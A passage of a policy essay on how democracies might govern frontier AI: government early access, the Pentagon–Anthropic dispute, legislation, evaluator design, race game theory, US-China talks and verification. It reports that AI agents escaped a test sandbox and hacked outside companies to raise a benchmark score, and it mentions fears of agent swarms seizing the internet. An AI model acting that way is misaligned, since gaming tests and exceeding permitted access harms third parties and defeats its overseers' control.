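But it wasn't democratic control in any strong sense, because Congress hadn't set the criteria for approving a customer or given anyone a right to appeal. Suppose two security firms apply and officials approve only one. The other loses business and can't tell whether officials rejected it for failing a safety check, filling in a form badly or criticising the president. An administration that can decide such cases privately has the power to reward its friends, whether or not it uses that power.

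The administration later made its approach more regular. An executive order of 2 June had provided for a review period before release and, according to EY, a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that by early August a White House framework let companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. A standard period is fairer than a private request, but the framework's threshold is classified and companies can decline to take part.

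Publishing the criteria for early access, giving refused customers reasons and setting an end date would fix much of this without slowing officials down. An inspector from outside the White House could later check whether similar applicants received similar treatment.

### The Defense Department and forbidden uses

Early access to GPT-5.6 raised the question of who may use a model, while the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department was about what a government may use one for. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026, the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems.

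Anthropic sued in March. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

The department had a serious democratic argument. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier could decide which lawful missions its products served, companies would gain a veto over defence policy. The department could reasonably have bought from someone else, but the label also pressured other contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, which punished the company for its terms.

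Anthropic argued that existing law doesn't protect people well enough. In his June essay, Amodei warns that AI could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information, an ability that lawmakers never considered when writing civil liberties law. He also argues that human professionals are more likely than automated weapons to object to an illegal order. If he is right, "any lawful purpose" allows far more than legislators expected.

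That is a reason to favor new legislation over Anthropic's policy, which the company could change at any time. Congress could decide which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons to forbid, and its rules would bind every supplier and administration. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve major government uses of AI, much as the Senate approves senior officials. It rests on a similar worry that a president who can replace soldiers and civil servants with AI loses the check that their differing values now provide.

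Both cases show why giving a decision to the government doesn't guarantee that the public controls it. A statute passed after open debate and enforced by courts gives the public much more control than an official's request or a threat from a government buyer, although all three come from elected governments.

### Why the laws come late

The FRONTIER Act shows how slow Congress can be. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with support from the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which increase with a developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

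Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate, having seen the consequences of doing nothing.

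Expertise is also scarce. OpenAI's own blueprint, published in June, would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body, the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties in the blueprint have to be carried out in sequence and that the early steps are missing. For example, an auditor can't certify that a model is safe until somebody has developed a reliable test and trained people to run it. Those people are expensive, and most federal salaries stop at about $200,000, a fraction of what a frontier developer pays a good researcher.

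Companies also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in $125 million in about 16 hours, so either side could spend far more. When AI companies fund both sides, voters may hear mainly about the rules that some company wants.

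Federal and state governments also disagree over who should regulate. Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would have preempted state laws for three years. Developers argue, with some justification, that they release the same model in every state and shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. But so far only states have passed comprehensive laws on frontier models. If Congress replaces those laws with something weaker, the public could have less protection, and years might pass before Congress acted again.

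### Writing a law that lasts

A legislature can deal with some of these problems by letting an agency write the detailed rules. It could decide how much risk is acceptable, which is mainly a question of values, and let the agency choose and update the tests. The October draft gave the Commerce Department no such power. Nat Purser of the AI auditing organisation AVERI told Hashim that if Congress overrides state laws, it should at least create federal rules that can "evolve in time". Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to delegate the power explicitly. Congress should also limit that power, because the agency could use it to loosen tests for bad reasons as well as to tighten them for good ones.

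Expiry dates force legislators to revisit a law. Three years is a long time in this field. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it will grow about 200-fold in that time. Which provisions expire matters more than the date. An expiring ban on state laws gives companies that want national rules a reason to negotiate, because states regain their powers if Congress does nothing. If the safety duties expire instead, developers have a reason to cause a deadlock, because they gain from one.

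Fixed triggers make a rule apply automatically when a model passes some threshold. The amount of computing used in training is the easiest trigger to measure, but it goes out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in about two years, and a model trained that way would no longer come under California's law. Lawfare argues more broadly that many bills treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not fit later models. A trigger based on ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help, would last longer but require a good test.

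Private regulators could supply some of the missing expertise. In the "regulatory markets" approach that Amodei's June essay suggests, the government sets standards, and licensed private organisations check whether models meet them. These organisations can pay competitive salaries and develop new tests quickly. But they also want business, and a developer can drop a strict regulator and hire another. Banks did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis, when they could choose which agency rated their securities.

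Assigning evaluators at random would make it much harder for developers to shop for a lenient one. Suppose each of five evaluators independently has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the developer can try them all and submit only the best result, its chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the government picks one at random and its result is binding, the chance is 20%. Anthropic's draft would have let companies pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but a company that chooses its evaluator can still refuse to rehire a strict one. A safer system would have developers pay a fee into a common fund, which the government would use to pay the evaluators.

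These remedies work better together. For example, a law could impose a 30-day hold whenever an assigned evaluator finds an ability on a published list. The hold would start even if officials were busy or the president favored the developer. The regulator could extend it only by giving written reasons, which the developer or an affected group could challenge in court. A mistaken 30-day hold on a model that earns $3 billion a quarter would cost its developer about $1 billion, so companies would lobby hard over the list. That is a good reason for the legislature to debate and vote on the list in public, before anyone knows which models it will stop.

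## Keeping an agreed pace when rivals may not

A 30-day hold in American law would bind every developer in the United States but none in China. Opponents of a slowdown argue that a country that lets its public hold back AI companies will lose the lead to one that doesn't. Companies can make the same argument about their competitors. Landemore and Tang describe a race between companies nested inside a race between countries. The main argument in Washington against binding rules at home is "If we slow down, China wins," so ending the race between countries would also make it easier to end the race between companies.

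The argument about rivals is much weaker against some rules than others. Holding back a public release reduces a developer's sales, but its researchers can keep working and foreign rivals have less to copy. A cap on research, or a required wait before a new model may help build its successor, does delay the next model and could therefore put a country's lead at risk.

### Two games

Suppose two sides each choose whether to keep the agreed pace or race ahead. The numbers are illustrative ratings of how good each outcome is for one side.

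| This side's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In both games, each side does better if both keep the agreed pace than if both race, and does worst if it keeps the pace while its rival races. The games differ only in what a side gets if it races while its rival keeps the pace.

If that is worth 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat for days. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, but then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter goes after it only if he doubts that the others will stay. Suppose a side thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*:

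- average result of pacing = 4*p*
- average result of racing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Pacing is better when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is above two-thirds.

If racing alone is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives 2 + 3*p* on average and pacing gives 4*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival paces, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*. Even a side certain that its rival will pace does better by racing. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by pacing.

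Trust can be enough to hold rivals to an agreed pace if each prefers to keep it as long as the others do, as in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by going faster whatever the others do, so something has to change the payoffs. A law with large enough fines can change them within a country, but no government can fine both the United States and China.

### Which game the race resembles

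Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, because every side would gain more from slowing down together than from a brief lead that could end in disaster for the leader too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

Much of this disagreement is about the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose that winning the race is worth 6 to a country that keeps control of its AI and nothing to one that loses it. A government that puts the chance of losing control at one in two values racing alone at 3, so it is in a stag hunt. A government that puts the chance at one in six values racing alone at 5, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The switch between the two games comes at a one in three chance. Two governments could therefore agree about chips and models but disagree about whether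 to race, because they estimate this risk differently.

American officials mostly talk as if winning the AI race were everything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Dario Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects that Chinese projects will either run the alignment risks that American companies try to prevent or, if they avoid those risks, be able to dominate democracies militarily.

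Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a contradiction in Amodei's writing. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI could escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes it will obey whichever state builds it. The contradiction is only partial, since he does mention alignment risks in China. Amodei's argument shows why keeping the agreed pace while a rival races would be terrible, which both games already assume. It doesn't show that racing while the rival keeps the pace is better than both sides keeping it, which would have to be true for the race to be a prisoner's dilemma.

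A rival may also act to avoid losing. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A government that takes this risk seriously should see less value in racing alone.

The two sides may have different payoffs, because a slowdown suits whoever is ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. China could make the same complaint about the United States. If pacing together would freeze the American lead, it might be worth only 2.5 to China. China would then do better by racing alone, which is worth 3, and racing would also be its better choice if the United States raced. The Americans would expect China to race and would race too, even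 if they would have preferred that both sides pace.

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips. The controls help preserve the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but they also make an agreement less attractive to Beijing.

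### The executives agree and the president doesn't

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

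A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, including technical tools and rules (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

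*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the letter's signers wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Preparing first is sensible because nobody can build a system for checking a rival's data centres in the week it is needed. OpenAI supported the effort as a company, and said in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

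Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

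He thought proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. Current models are far more informative, so he could now say what to do with the extra time. Under his three-step plan, each company admits embedded evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

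Within hours, Altman agreed and made the same promise about evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Google's leaders also supported a coordinated slowdown. Such statements are weak evidence that anyone will slow down. A company that meant to race would say the same thing, because racing scores 3 or 5 when its rivals hold back and only 2 when they don't. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence, because keeping it would hurt a company that intended to cheat.

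The second step could also break antitrust law, which generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They have reason to be suspicious, since a private agreement that delays a dangerous model could also delay a cheaper one. If a statute set the pace, the companies wouldn't need to negotiate it among themselves.

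President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the same proposal an American containment strategy, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. A slowdown can hardly give each country an advantage over the other. The American and Chinese reactions fit a stag hunt in which neither hunter trusts the other, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides want an excuse to race.

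### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began with a proposal to alert each other to serious AI incidents, which Bessent made to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. When Xi Jinping visited the White House that week, he and Trump agreed to set up the alert channel. They also launched a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

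On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue between the two countries includes no commitment to slow development.

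Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

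None of this lets either country check how fast the other is going, but the alert channel could still help indirectly. If Chinese officials learned of a few more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and American officials learned of some in China, both might become less confident that the winner of a race would control what it had built. That would move them towards the stag hunt. But each government would have to admit to embarrassing failures that its rival might exploit. The exchange on testing may be more useful, since the two countries would have to agree on how to recognise a dangerous model before they could agree to limit such models.

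### What verification would have to show

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs and stopping dangerous research. Because the parties don't trust each other, verification is a central part of the plan. Inspectors would have to answer roughly four questions, from the easiest to the hardest:

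1. How many advanced chips does each country have, and where are they?
2. Is anyone using them for a training run larger than the agreement allows?
3. Is a company using a new model to build the next one before its waiting period ends?
4. Is anyone doing forbidden research on a small scale?

An agreement between rivals would be easier to check if it limited computing power than if it copied Amodei's waiting period. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity, whereas a company's use of its own model shows up only in its internal records, and a researcher with a new idea may leave no trace. However, better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computing power.

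Inspectors would need to catch large violations quickly, but they wouldn't need to catch every violation. If both countries agree to go at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed, it gains half a month of progress every month, or three months if inspectors take six months to notice. A country that started well ahead could lose three months and still lead, but one that started behind would fall further back, so China may reasonably want stricter inspections than the United States does.

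Good inspections can even turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for both sides to go back to racing on equal terms. Racing alone, which used to pay 5, now pays on average:

5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*

The expected payoff from racing alone drops below 4 once *d* is above one-third. If inspectors catch two cheats in three, it is 3, as in the stag hunt. The honest side also gets 2 instead of 0 whenever inspectors catch its rival, so it needs to be only 40% confident, rather than 67%, that the rival will pace. No world government has to punish cheating, because each side can do so by racing again.

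Both countries must still believe whoever does the inspecting. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly for this role. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification, drawing on decades of arms control between states that distrusted each other. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which would help to get the work started. But its resolutions don't bind members, so it could design inspections, but Washington and Beijing would still have to let the inspectors in.

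### How long one democracy could go slower alone

According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks that without an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the four-to-seven-month gap AISI found between open-weight and closed models is a rough estimate of that lead, at least in cyber ability. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete still doubles every 4.7 months, the leading models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the Chinese models can.

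The true lead could be larger, because American companies have much stronger models they haven't released, or smaller, if Chinese companies are also holding back their best models. The lead also varies by field. Bauschard notes that one country can have the best model while another uses more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals.

Suppose China continues at its present speed and the United States slows down alone. The table shows how long its lead would last.

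| American speed, compared with China's | With a four-month lead | With a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half | 8 months | 14 months |
| 80% | 20 months | 35 months |

The lead lasts much longer if American developers slow down only a little, but the total delay is the same in every row. By the time China catches up, they are four to seven months behind where they would otherwise have been, which is less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

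Some of the proposed rules would fit within this limit. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months, which would use up between 60% and all of the lead. The 15% cap on capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean estimated would gain a year, would not fit unless China also slowed down or the lead grew.

The lead might last longer than the table suggests, because followers partly depend on the leader. In distillation, for example, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. If half of China's progress came from copying American models, an American slowdown would slow China by half as much. The lead would shrink half as fast, and the total delay would double to between 8 and 14 months. Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Such a crackdown would slow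 followers further.

The other way to protect a lead is to restrict rivals' access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors short of chips, but training a frontier model without large numbers of them is hard.

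A legislature could write the limit into its law, for example by ending the slower pace if independent testers found that the best Chinese model was within two months of the best American one. With a lead of four to seven months, that would leave two to five months for safety work. American companies would have a reason to exaggerate China's progress, so the testers should have no stake in the result. They would also need access to unreleased American models to measure the gap properly. Choosing two months rather than one or four requires a judgement about whether losing the lead or losing control is the worse danger, and a citizens' assembly could make that judgement before the law takes effect.
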